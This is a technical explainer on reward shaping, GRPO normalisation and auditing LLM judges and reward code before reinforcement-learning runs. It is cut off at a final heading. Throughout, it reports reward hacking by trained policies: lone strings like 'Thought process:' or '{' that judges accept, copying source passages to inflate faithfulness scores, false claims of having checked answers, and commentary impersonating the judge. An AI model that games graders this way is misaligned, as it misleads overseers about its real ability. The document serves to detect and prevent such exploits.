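*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) works out when an added reward term is harmless. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on the paper start with a bicycle that must move through a row of positions to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle can keep riding back and forth and gain 1 point per round trip. This happened in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because the reward added points for approaching the goal and subtracted none for moving away.

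The remedy is to charge 3 points for moving back. In general, the designer gives each state *s* a *potential* Φ(*s*), such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal, and adds this to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. Over three steps, the discounted total is

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

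Over *T* steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel, and the sum *telescopes* to γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This depends on the starting state, which the policy cannot change, so all attempts from the same start lose the same amount and keep their ranking.

The same argument works for single decisions. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the total reward that the best policy can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. With shaping, it becomes Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) does not depend on the action, the best action stays the same. The identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

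A poor estimate for Φ may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. The proof requires that the shaping term and the main reward use the same γ, and that Φ depend only on the state. For attempts of finite length, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that every final state must have a potential of zero, since otherwise the policy could gain by stopping in a state that only looks promising. If γ is 1, every attempt must also end eventually.

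It is less clear whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that it may, while *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends keeping it fixed because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. The telescoping sum may offer a way to reconcile them. Φ(*s*₁) appears in the sum once when the attempt enters *s*₁ and once when it leaves, and the two terms cancel only if the program uses the same value both times.

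Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any addition without this form, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment unless the designer knows more about the environment. Rewards written by language models usually lack this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which attempt scores best, and that a bonus repeated at every step can let an attempt score higher by finishing later. A developer who wants the guarantee could have the model write only Φ and let fixed code compute the difference.

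### Why bonuses for format and length are different

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A potential-based term whose potential Φ is zero at the end adds up to −Φ(prompt) for every answer. A bonus of 0.1 for correct tags gives some answers 0.1 and others nothing, so it does not have this form. To fit, it would have to subtract the 0.1 again at the end, and correct tags would then no longer raise the total reward.

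Such a bonus can change which policy is optimal when it conflicts with correctness. If the policy can write an answer that is both correct and well formatted, that answer still earns the most. But suppose that on a hard problem, long reasoning gives the right answer 60% of the time and short reasoning 50%. With 1 point for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, long reasoning earns 0.6 on average and short reasoning 0.7. The best policy under this reward therefore uses short reasoning and solves 50% of such problems instead of 60%.

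Potential-based terms are of little use in GRPO when each rollout receives a single reward, because they add the same constant to all eight rollouts and subtracting the group mean removes it. Any shaping term that does affect such a run is therefore not covered by the guarantee. Potentials become useful when the training program gives separate credit to steps or tokens. *Length Value Model* describes a potential based on predicted length, which spreads feedback over the tokens without directly rewarding short answers. The better version of Fan's search term also telescopes, but it leaves a net reward for ending with better evidence, so it can still change which policy is optimal.

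### How GRPO enlarges a small bonus

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight on a shaping term when nothing else in the reward varies within the group, so even a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1.0 and a format bonus is worth 0.1. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and four earn the bonus, the mean is 0.05 and the sample standard deviation is 0.053, so the formatted answers get an advantage of (0.1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.053, or about 0.94. Four correct answers earning 1.0 in a group of eight, with the other four earning 0, would get the same advantage.

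| Group of eight | Rewards | Advantages | Gap that format makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, four formatted | 0.1 and 0 | 0.94 and −0.94 | 1.87 |
| All wrong, one formatted | 0.1 and 0 | 2.47 and −0.35 | 2.83 |
| Four correct and four wrong, half of each formatted | 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0 | 1.02, 0.84, −0.84 and −1.02 | 0.19 |

The bonus counts for ten times as much in the first group as in the last. It has the most influence on prompts that the policy cannot solve. On those prompts, the update also reinforces the wrong reasoning in the formatted answers, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If all eight answers are correct, the bonus again determines the whole update, but the answers it reinforces are correct.

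Much smaller terms can have the same effect. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) changed the raw reward by at most about 0.01 before normalising rewards into advantages. Changing one response's reward also shifts the mean and standard deviation used for normalisation, so it changes the advantages of responses whose own rewards stayed the same.

Leaving out the division would give the four formatted answers 0.05, against 0.5 for four correct ones, which is closer to what the designer meant. However, when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools without the division, the model never used the right format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, the model used the right format 76% of the time, and its average accuracy was only slightly higher. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure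 without the division to unstable training. Another possible explanation is that ordinary GRPO taught the model the format by enlarging the bonus in groups with equal correctness.

### Normalising each term separately

Liu and colleagues propose a different repair, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). Instead of adding the terms and normalising the sum, GDPO normalises each term within the group and then adds the results:

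advantage = *w*₁A₁ + *w*₂A₂ + …

A₁ is the advantage computed from one term alone, such as correctness, and *w*₁ is its weight. A final step rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts.

GDPO keeps distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose two rollouts are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the first rollout earns nothing. GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one point or two. If the second earns two, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the final rescaling.

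GDPO helps with the format example only if the developer applies the weight after normalisation. When all eight answers are wrong, the format term alone still produces advantages of 0.94 and −0.94. Applying a weight of 0.1 at that point reduces them to 0.094 and −0.094, and the batch step keeps them small relative to those of other prompts. If the reward code instead multiplies the bonus by 0.1 before normalisation, normalisation cancels the weight, as it does in GRPO.

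In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. For a model twice the size, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points. These improvements are useful but modest. Combining GDPO with a change to the reward produced larger ones.

### Gating the bonus, and what length limits cost

A *gated* bonus applies only when the answer is correct. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they all get zero reward, however neat they are, and the group has no effect on the policy.

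Liu and colleagues tested this with a length bonus. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 500 steps on competition mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, bonus for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, bonus only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
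| GDPO, bonus for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, bonus only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The ungated bonus made answers much shorter but less accurate. The test allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, so truncation during testing does not explain the lost accuracy. Gating recovered some or all of it by allowing longer answers when they were needed. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 2.3-point gain over the untrained model is uncertain, but the differences in length are far too large to be chance.

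On the easier MATH problems, GRPO with the ungated bonus cut overlong answers from 26.0% to 0.5% while accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%. This suggests the length limit removed mostly unnecessary text. On AIME, it also removed reasoning that mattered. Another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, lost 9.1 points there with GRPO and 6.8 with GDPO. A developer who tests a length penalty only on easy problems would miss these losses.

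Reducing the bonus's weight is a less reliable fix. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often AIME answers exceeded the length limit, and the policy wrote clearly longer answers only at 0.25. Staying short is much easier than solving the problem, so the policy learns it first. In training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Once the bonus depended on correctness, adjusting its weight had a steadier effect.

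Liu and colleagues then trained on programming with an additional, ungated reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO on the CodeContests problems, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the share of tests passed barely changed. On Taco, another problem set, errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. Part of that drop may be because a program can avoid errors by doing very little.

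Gating can also work the other way, with a correct answer earning its reward only if it is in the right format. In the training of *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred model, a mathematics or programming answer got 0 if it hit the limit of 16,384 tokens or lacked a single final answer with the required Arabic marker. Formatting then earns almost nothing on its own. But a correct answer in the wrong format also earns nothing, so the policy must already produce the right format some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes a search agent whose queries were malformed before supervised fine-tuning, so every rollout failed the format check in the same way and the reward stayed flat. Training the policy to imitate a few good examples first may be safer than adding a format bonus.

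Some rewards combine multiplication and addition. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0 and 2, depending on how well the retrieved evidence supports the answer. A wrong answer gets zero from this product, however well the evidence supports it. After the multiplication, the formula subtracts 0.5 for a missing answer tag or 0.3 for an answer under 50 characters. These penalties also apply to wrong answers, so they can still determine the advantages in a group where every answer is wrong.

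### Clipping bonuses and filtering groups

Capping the total bonus keeps wrong answers below correct ones. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives 0.375 for a properly closed reasoning section and 0.375 for a non-empty answer after it, a total of 0.75, which is less than the 1.0 for a correct result. The cap keeps this order in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, but when all the answers in a group are wrong, normalisation enlarges the bonus regardless of the cap.

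*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) combines a cap with a gate. Gwak and Ritter had no reference answers, so they gave each response 1 if it agreed with the policy's most common answer and −1 if it didn't. Only the agreeing responses received a further term, capped at 0.05 in either direction, that favoured certain patterns in the model's uncertainty as it wrote. After training on 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged about 2 points higher across four benchmarks with the term than without it. That comparison tests the term as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. Gwak and Ritter also point out that when all the responses agree, the term's small weight almost cancels out, and the auxiliary score alone sets the advantages.

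Even a reward that ranks every answer correctly can teach a bad habit. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a model gathered information by making probes and then committed to a set of items, ideally the smallest sufficient one. The original reward gave 0.20 for an exact answer and most of the rest as partial credit, and the model learned to pad its answers. A padded set that contained everything needed could earn at least 0.65, before a small penalty for probes. Leaving out an item to gain the last few tenths risked losing much more. The revised reward raised the amount for exactness to 0.50, cut the partial credit and subtracted 0.05 for each surplus item. This widened the gap between an exact answer and a padded one from a little over 0.20 to at least 0.55.

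Another option is to drop groups in which only the bonus differs. *ReMaRL* (2026) trains a policy to choose which positions a frozen text-generating model fills in next. It discards every group whose correctness rewards are all equal and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Its reward has no bonuses, so the experiment shows that the filter is practical but not that it prevents damage from shaping. If the reward includes a bonus, the developer must apply the filter to correctness before adding the bonus. Otherwise the filter would keep a group of eight wrong answers with mixed formatting, because their rewards differ. The filter also discards groups in which every answer is correct, where a length bonus does the least harm, so it may be better to drop only the groups in which every answer is wrong.

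### A format penalty that increased copying

These repairs don't help if a term rewards the wrong behaviour. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Developers often grade such models with judges that have no reference answer and check only criteria such as faithfulness to the documents. Nagori trained policies with GRPO and GDPO, replacing the judges' criteria with word-matching measures that take little compute. The policies learned to copy passages from the documents, which gives high word overlap without answering the question.

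A controlled experiment tested a format penalty and cleaning in all four combinations, with six matched random seeds. The penalty was *saturating*, meaning that it stops growing at a limit. It raised the rate of verbatim copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 for cleaning alone. The design gives good evidence that the penalty caused the increase, but it doesn't show why. The reason may be the arithmetic of GRPO. If most answers in a group reach the limit, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels out. Normalisation then enlarges the remaining differences, including those in overlap with the documents.

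On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, policies trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21 accuracy, against 0.51 for the base model. These figures count only answers that a policy stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A judge without reference answers would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful. Copying also left more answers unscored. A common automatic faithfulness metric returned no result for 28–41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% for the base model.

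Some tricks did more harm than others. Accuracy fell when the policy copied text instead of answering, but when it answered first and copied afterwards, the answer was intact and followed by unnecessary text. Policies that repeated the question inside tags lost no accuracy. The copying occurred in three model families and on documents published after the models' training data ended, so memorised text does not explain it.

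*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that penalising copying pushed a policy away from its sources and towards refusing to answer. Strengthening the KL penalty doesn't remove the shortcut either, because the optimal policy still favours whatever raises the reward. A stronger penalty shrinks the shortcut and the useful gains together. In the paper's alternative, the training program scores each sentence separately and gives credit for agreeing with the sources only to sentences that the policy wrote itself.

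## Testing graders and reward code before training

Testing a grader takes some expert time and a little compute, but a bad grader can waste a whole training run. It makes sense to check first whether graders agree with experts, which rules out many of them quickly, and then to search for loopholes only in those that pass.

### Agreement with expert labels

A developer can test a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of experts who have marked the same answers as good or bad. The answers should come from the policy being trained, on the prompts it will train on, because a grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a widely used rule-based mathematics checker rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. The strong models solved harder problems, whose answers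 the rules often failed to match. Expert time is scarce, so a strong model can label most of the answers once people have checked its labels on a sample. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o this way, after comparing its labels with those of two human annotators on 1,000 answers.

Raw accuracy is a poor summary when most answers are bad. If 20% of answers are right, a broken grader that rejects everything still agrees with the experts 80% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

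kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater accepts an answer. It is 0.8 for the grader that rejects everything, so that grader's kappa is 0. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones accepts 26% of all answers and agrees with the experts on 90%. Its chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.644, and its kappa is 0.72.

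The two statistics can differ widely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which cannot explain all of it. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figures leave out every pair that people called a tie, and the kappas probably include those pairs. A developer who reports both statistics should compute them on the same pairs.

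*Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance, but it works with more than two raters and with ordered scales, where an 8 is closer to a 7 than to a 2. It suits a panel of experts who rate answers from 1 to 10.

For a grader that returns a score, the *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a random good answer scores higher than a random bad one, with ties counting half. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) computes it from judges' raw scores of 0 to 10, then reports accuracy at a threshold that allows 5% false positives. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so a developer should also compute the AUC separately for each prompt. A judge that gives higher scores to answers on easy prompts can have a good overall AUC even if it ranks the answers to each prompt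 at random.

### Errors at the expected success rate

The harm from false positives depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. Suppose again that 20 of 100 rollouts are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It rewards 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 31% of its rewards go to wrong answers. In general, for a success rate *s*:

share of rewards going to wrong answers = (1 − *s*) × FPR ÷ [*s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR]

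FPR is the false-positive rate, and TPR is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 90%.

| Rollouts that are right | Rewards to wrong answers, FPR 10% | Rewards to wrong answers, FPR 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 30% |
| 20% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 3% | 1% |

The developer can estimate the success rate by sampling several answers per prompt from the untrained policy, and should do the calculation separately for hard and easy prompts. The labelled set also has to contain enough wrong answers. If it has 300 and the measured false-positive rate is 10%, the true rate could easily be 7% or 13%.

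Training can still succeed with a 31% share, since a right answer still earns far more on average than a wrong one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed all the test results in a randomly chosen share of groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average validation score stayed within 1 percentage point of training on correct results, although the 95% interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. They chose the errors at random each time, so the policy had no consistent mistake to exploit.

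A real judge's mistakes were more harmful. When Qwen3 4B's predictions were used in place of real test runs, it accepted over 90% of the results that should have passed, yet the policy's score peaked at 0.704. The policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with real tests. The smaller judge had lower *precision*, the share of accepted results that are right. But precision also falls when the policy gets worse, as Plesner and colleagues point out. A fair comparison of two judges therefore has to use the same set of answers.

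### Empty and degenerate answers

Some answers deserve no reward on any prompt, so a developer can use them to test a grader without expert labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered that their judge was rewarding such answers when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, typically openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them even though it had the reference answer.

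They then tried ten such strings on various judges. "Thought process:" fooled some large open-weight models on 60% to 90% of questions, and a single colon fooled GPT-4o on up to 35%. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote of its verdicts, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the answer with the reference, helped a lot. Training the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary examples, and the false-positive rate on the ten strings fell almost to zero.

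Newer judges vary in which strings they wrongly accept and how often. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two models released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other 12 strings. A developer therefore has to test the exact judge, prompt and settings that the run will use.

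A useful test set includes an empty answer, a single symbol, an opening phrase, random text, the question repeated, a bare claim that the answer is correct, an instruction to the grader, and a good answer to a different prompt. The empty answer is especially important when testing a rubric judge, which can give it points for avoiding faults. Testing variants also matters, because Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for a single string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for strings of the same kind.

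### Predicting which loophole the policy will exploit

A judge may fail many of these tests, and the developer needs to know which failures to fix first. The policy can only learn to exploit a flaw if it sometimes writes the pattern that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of rewards it can be expected to earn in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on it

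Take a run with 256 responses per step and two flawed patterns:

| Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have checked that the answer is correct | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| Says that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

The judge accepts the appeal to theorems more often, but the claim of having checked would lead to 2.7 times as many rewards, so the developer should fix the judge's handling of that claim first.

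To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. On its own, the policy almost never wrote any of the 14 patterns they tracked (19 times in 174,760 responses). So before GRPO, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and its share varied across three versions of the policy. This kept how often the policy wrote a pattern separate from how often judges accepted it. They then measured how often each version wrote each pattern and recorded their predictions before starting GRPO.

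The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps, with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of outputs that were wrong, accepted and of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The AUC in the table shows how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest in 24 of the runs:

| Measure taken before training | Runs where it ranked the first exploited pattern top | AUC |
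|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate alone is a good guide to which patterns are dangerous, but it doesn't reliably predict which one the policy will exploit first. The first patterns to become established had each earned a few hundred rewards by the time they did, and those with higher exposure reached that number sooner.

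Six further runs used only two planted patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The patterns were chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs. In the two runs that closely match the worked example, the claim of having checked took hold first, at steps 50 and 60. In one of them, the appeal to theorems followed at step 70 and later replaced it. Once one pattern makes up most of a group, another can become more common only if the judge accepts it more often, so exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones.

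Blocking a single pattern delayed exploitation only briefly. In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues rejected the pattern that the policy had exploited first, but another took hold 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. It appeared in 12 of 21 runs with planted patterns on problems the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of 12 runs on problems it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard prompts and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard prompt as on an easy one. To become more common, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the group average. One pattern with high exposure did not become more common because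 the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's responses as a whole.

These results come from one small policy and one kind of problem, and the hard and easy problems also came from different sources. In the main runs, planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and all 12 exploited runs started from three versions of the policy. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. A larger policy may find a pattern outside the 14 kinds this audit measures. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could also still make up 0.075% of responses and appear nearly 60 times in a 300-step run.

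### Repeated calls, order and wording

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent each answer and criterion to the judge five times and averaged the agreement over all ten pairs of verdicts. Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated comparisons 50 times with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini and found that preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average. When a judge's verdicts on code are unstable, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) suggests using executable tests instead.

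A judge can give consistent verdicts that are still wrong. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, scoring 0.992, but its win rate for the first answer was 19 percentage points from 50%. Such a judge is risky for training because the policy can learn to exploit a recurring error. Answer length had very little effect on any of the 21 judges, though the study used only one comparison prompt.

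The wording of the instruction matters more, especially for ratings. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on the same items under pairs of equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Among judges stable enough to measure, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for ratings from 1 to 5, and by 3.4 to 5.7 points for choices between two options. These figures exclude the disagreement that arose when the instruction stayed the same. Grouping the ratings into high and low cut the loss to 7.4 points. Llama 3 8B repeated all its ratings when the prompt was identical, but changed a third of them when the wording changed.

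This effect shows how many rewards depend on an arbitrary choice of words, though it does not add noise to training because the wording stays fixed during a run. The expert labels can help the developer choose between prompts. The developer should run the test through the same software as the training, since Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was less self-consistent inside an agent framework than through direct calls.

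### Test cases for reward code

Reward code needs its own tests, which target the faults described earlier:

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Trusted solutions, and right answers in unusual forms | Full reward |
| Plausible wrong answers, at least one for each known fault | No reward |
| Empty, truncated or malformed output | No reward, with the reason logged |
| A program that never ends | No reward once the time limit passes |
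| A correct but slow program, with the machines fully loaded | Full reward |
| A rollout that tries to read the answer or edit a test | No reward, and an alert |
| A judge's reply that contains no verdict | A retry, then no reward |

In the JudgeSense tests, a Claude Sonnet judge refused about a quarter of the requests to compare passages from a collection of COVID-19 research. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts unreadable replies, and how the program handles them, as part of a judge's reliability.

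A false-positive rate of zero can be misleading. Ray tested an open-source validator on 80 wrong tool calls, and it accepted none, but only because it could not parse any of them. Developers should therefore report how many inputs the code parsed. Ray also tested an open-source mathematics checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as the marked final answer. A stricter checker rejected all 60 and still accepted all 40 correct answers, although it could parse fewer of the inputs.

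Hidden tests matter most for code. On 20 programs that Ray prepared, a checker that used only visible tests and printed output accepted all 16 wrong programs. A checker with hidden tests rejected all 16 and accepted the four correct ones. After each fix, the developer should try new wrong answers. Ray's random search of ready-made responses found one that fooled the faulty mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials.

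The developer should test isolation by running real attacks from inside the sandbox, because a configuration file does not prove that the isolation works. Someone other than the model that wrote the code should work out the expected results, ideally from the task description before reading the code. A second model's approval does not replace running the tests, as Rajan's failed repairs of test suites showed.

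### What judge benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks help narrow the choice of judges, but they test different abilities. MT-Bench measures agreement with human preferences, JudgeBench uses difficult pairs of answers where one is objectively correct, and RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better answer in a labelled pair. The benchmark by Pan and colleagues tests verdicts on single rubric criteria. A judge can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. In the comparison by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

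A good score is also a poor predictor of how well a policy will train. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores could identify weak reward models, but that models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models or were trained on different prompts.

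A grader's average accuracy can hide rare but exploitable errors. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to check mathematical answers, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct answers it accepted from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with it scored only 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the less accurate original. The first policy had learned to output single symbols and gibberish that the fine-tuned checker accepted. Lyu and colleagues later found that this checker accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

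Benchmarks also rarely measure whether rewards differ within a GRPO group. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed set of answers but gave almost the same reward to every rollout in a group. A 1.7-billion-parameter version produced the best policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false. Ratings left fewer ties but lowered its accuracy in all four settings. Policies trained with the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins.

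The developer can check for tied rewards by scoring some groups of rollouts and counting the tied pairs in each. For example, if six rollouts in a group of eight score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie. The developer should also count the groups in which all the rewards are equal.

### When to let a run start

The right thresholds depend on the task and on how much harm a bad policy could do. As a starting point, a developer could require that:

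- on several hundred of the policy's own answers, the grader agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other;
- on the hardest prompts, less than 10% of rewards would go to wrong answers, which at a 20% success rate means a false-positive rate of at most 2.5% if the grader accepts 90% of right answers;
- empty and degenerate answers earn nothing, and any flawed pattern that the policy already writes has very low exposure;
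- most groups contain different rewards, and repeating a call changes a score by less than the usual difference between rollouts;
- the reward code passes cases that neither its author model nor anyone debugging it has seen, and attacks from inside the sandbox fail.

In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. That figure applies to their small policy and batches of 256 responses, so it is not a safe limit for other runs.

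If the grader is too lenient on hard prompts, the developer can improve it or start with easier prompts. A short pilot run scored by a separate grader is also worthwhile because it can catch loopholes that the policy finds quickly. In the runs with two planted patterns, for example, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60. But Huang and colleagues' policy began to exploit its checker only after about 450 steps, so a 100-step pilot would have missed the problem.

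## What happens when a model trains against a judge

A grader can pass every test before training and still fail during it, because training changes the policy, which may start to write answers unlike any in the tests. Researchers can't detect this from the grader's own scores, since training pushes them up whether or not the answers improve. They therefore also score the policy with something they keep out of training, such as an answer key or a *reference judge*, a stronger grader that never supplies the reward.

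### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when the training judge's score keeps rising while a better measure stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, counting only the stretch where true reward falls as the judge's reward rises, so a plateau in true reward does not count.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for trained reward models. Collecting enough human ratings was impractical, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its choices. When a policy then trained against one of the small models, the large model's score for it rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement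 learning, this curve fitted the results:

true score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original. α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. The score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models left α almost unchanged and lowered β, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger *d*. If α is 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79, and the policy can reach a KL divergence of 20 instead of 7.4 before its quality declines.

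Random error in the reward can't produce this fall by itself. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of reward then brings a fixed fraction of a point of quality (half, if the noise varies as much as the quality does), so quality rises more slowly than the reward but never falls. A fall therefore points to errors that depend on the answer, which the policy can seek out. A KL penalty didn't remove the problem in Gao and colleagues' runs. At any distance from the original policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early.

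Language-model judges can produce the same rise and fall. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy on held-out problems climbed to 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key would not have known when to stop training. The same policy reached 77.3% with the answer key as the reward. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Having the policy also criticize each solution before the judge evaluated it raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and largely prevented the decline.

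### Judges that reason before scoring

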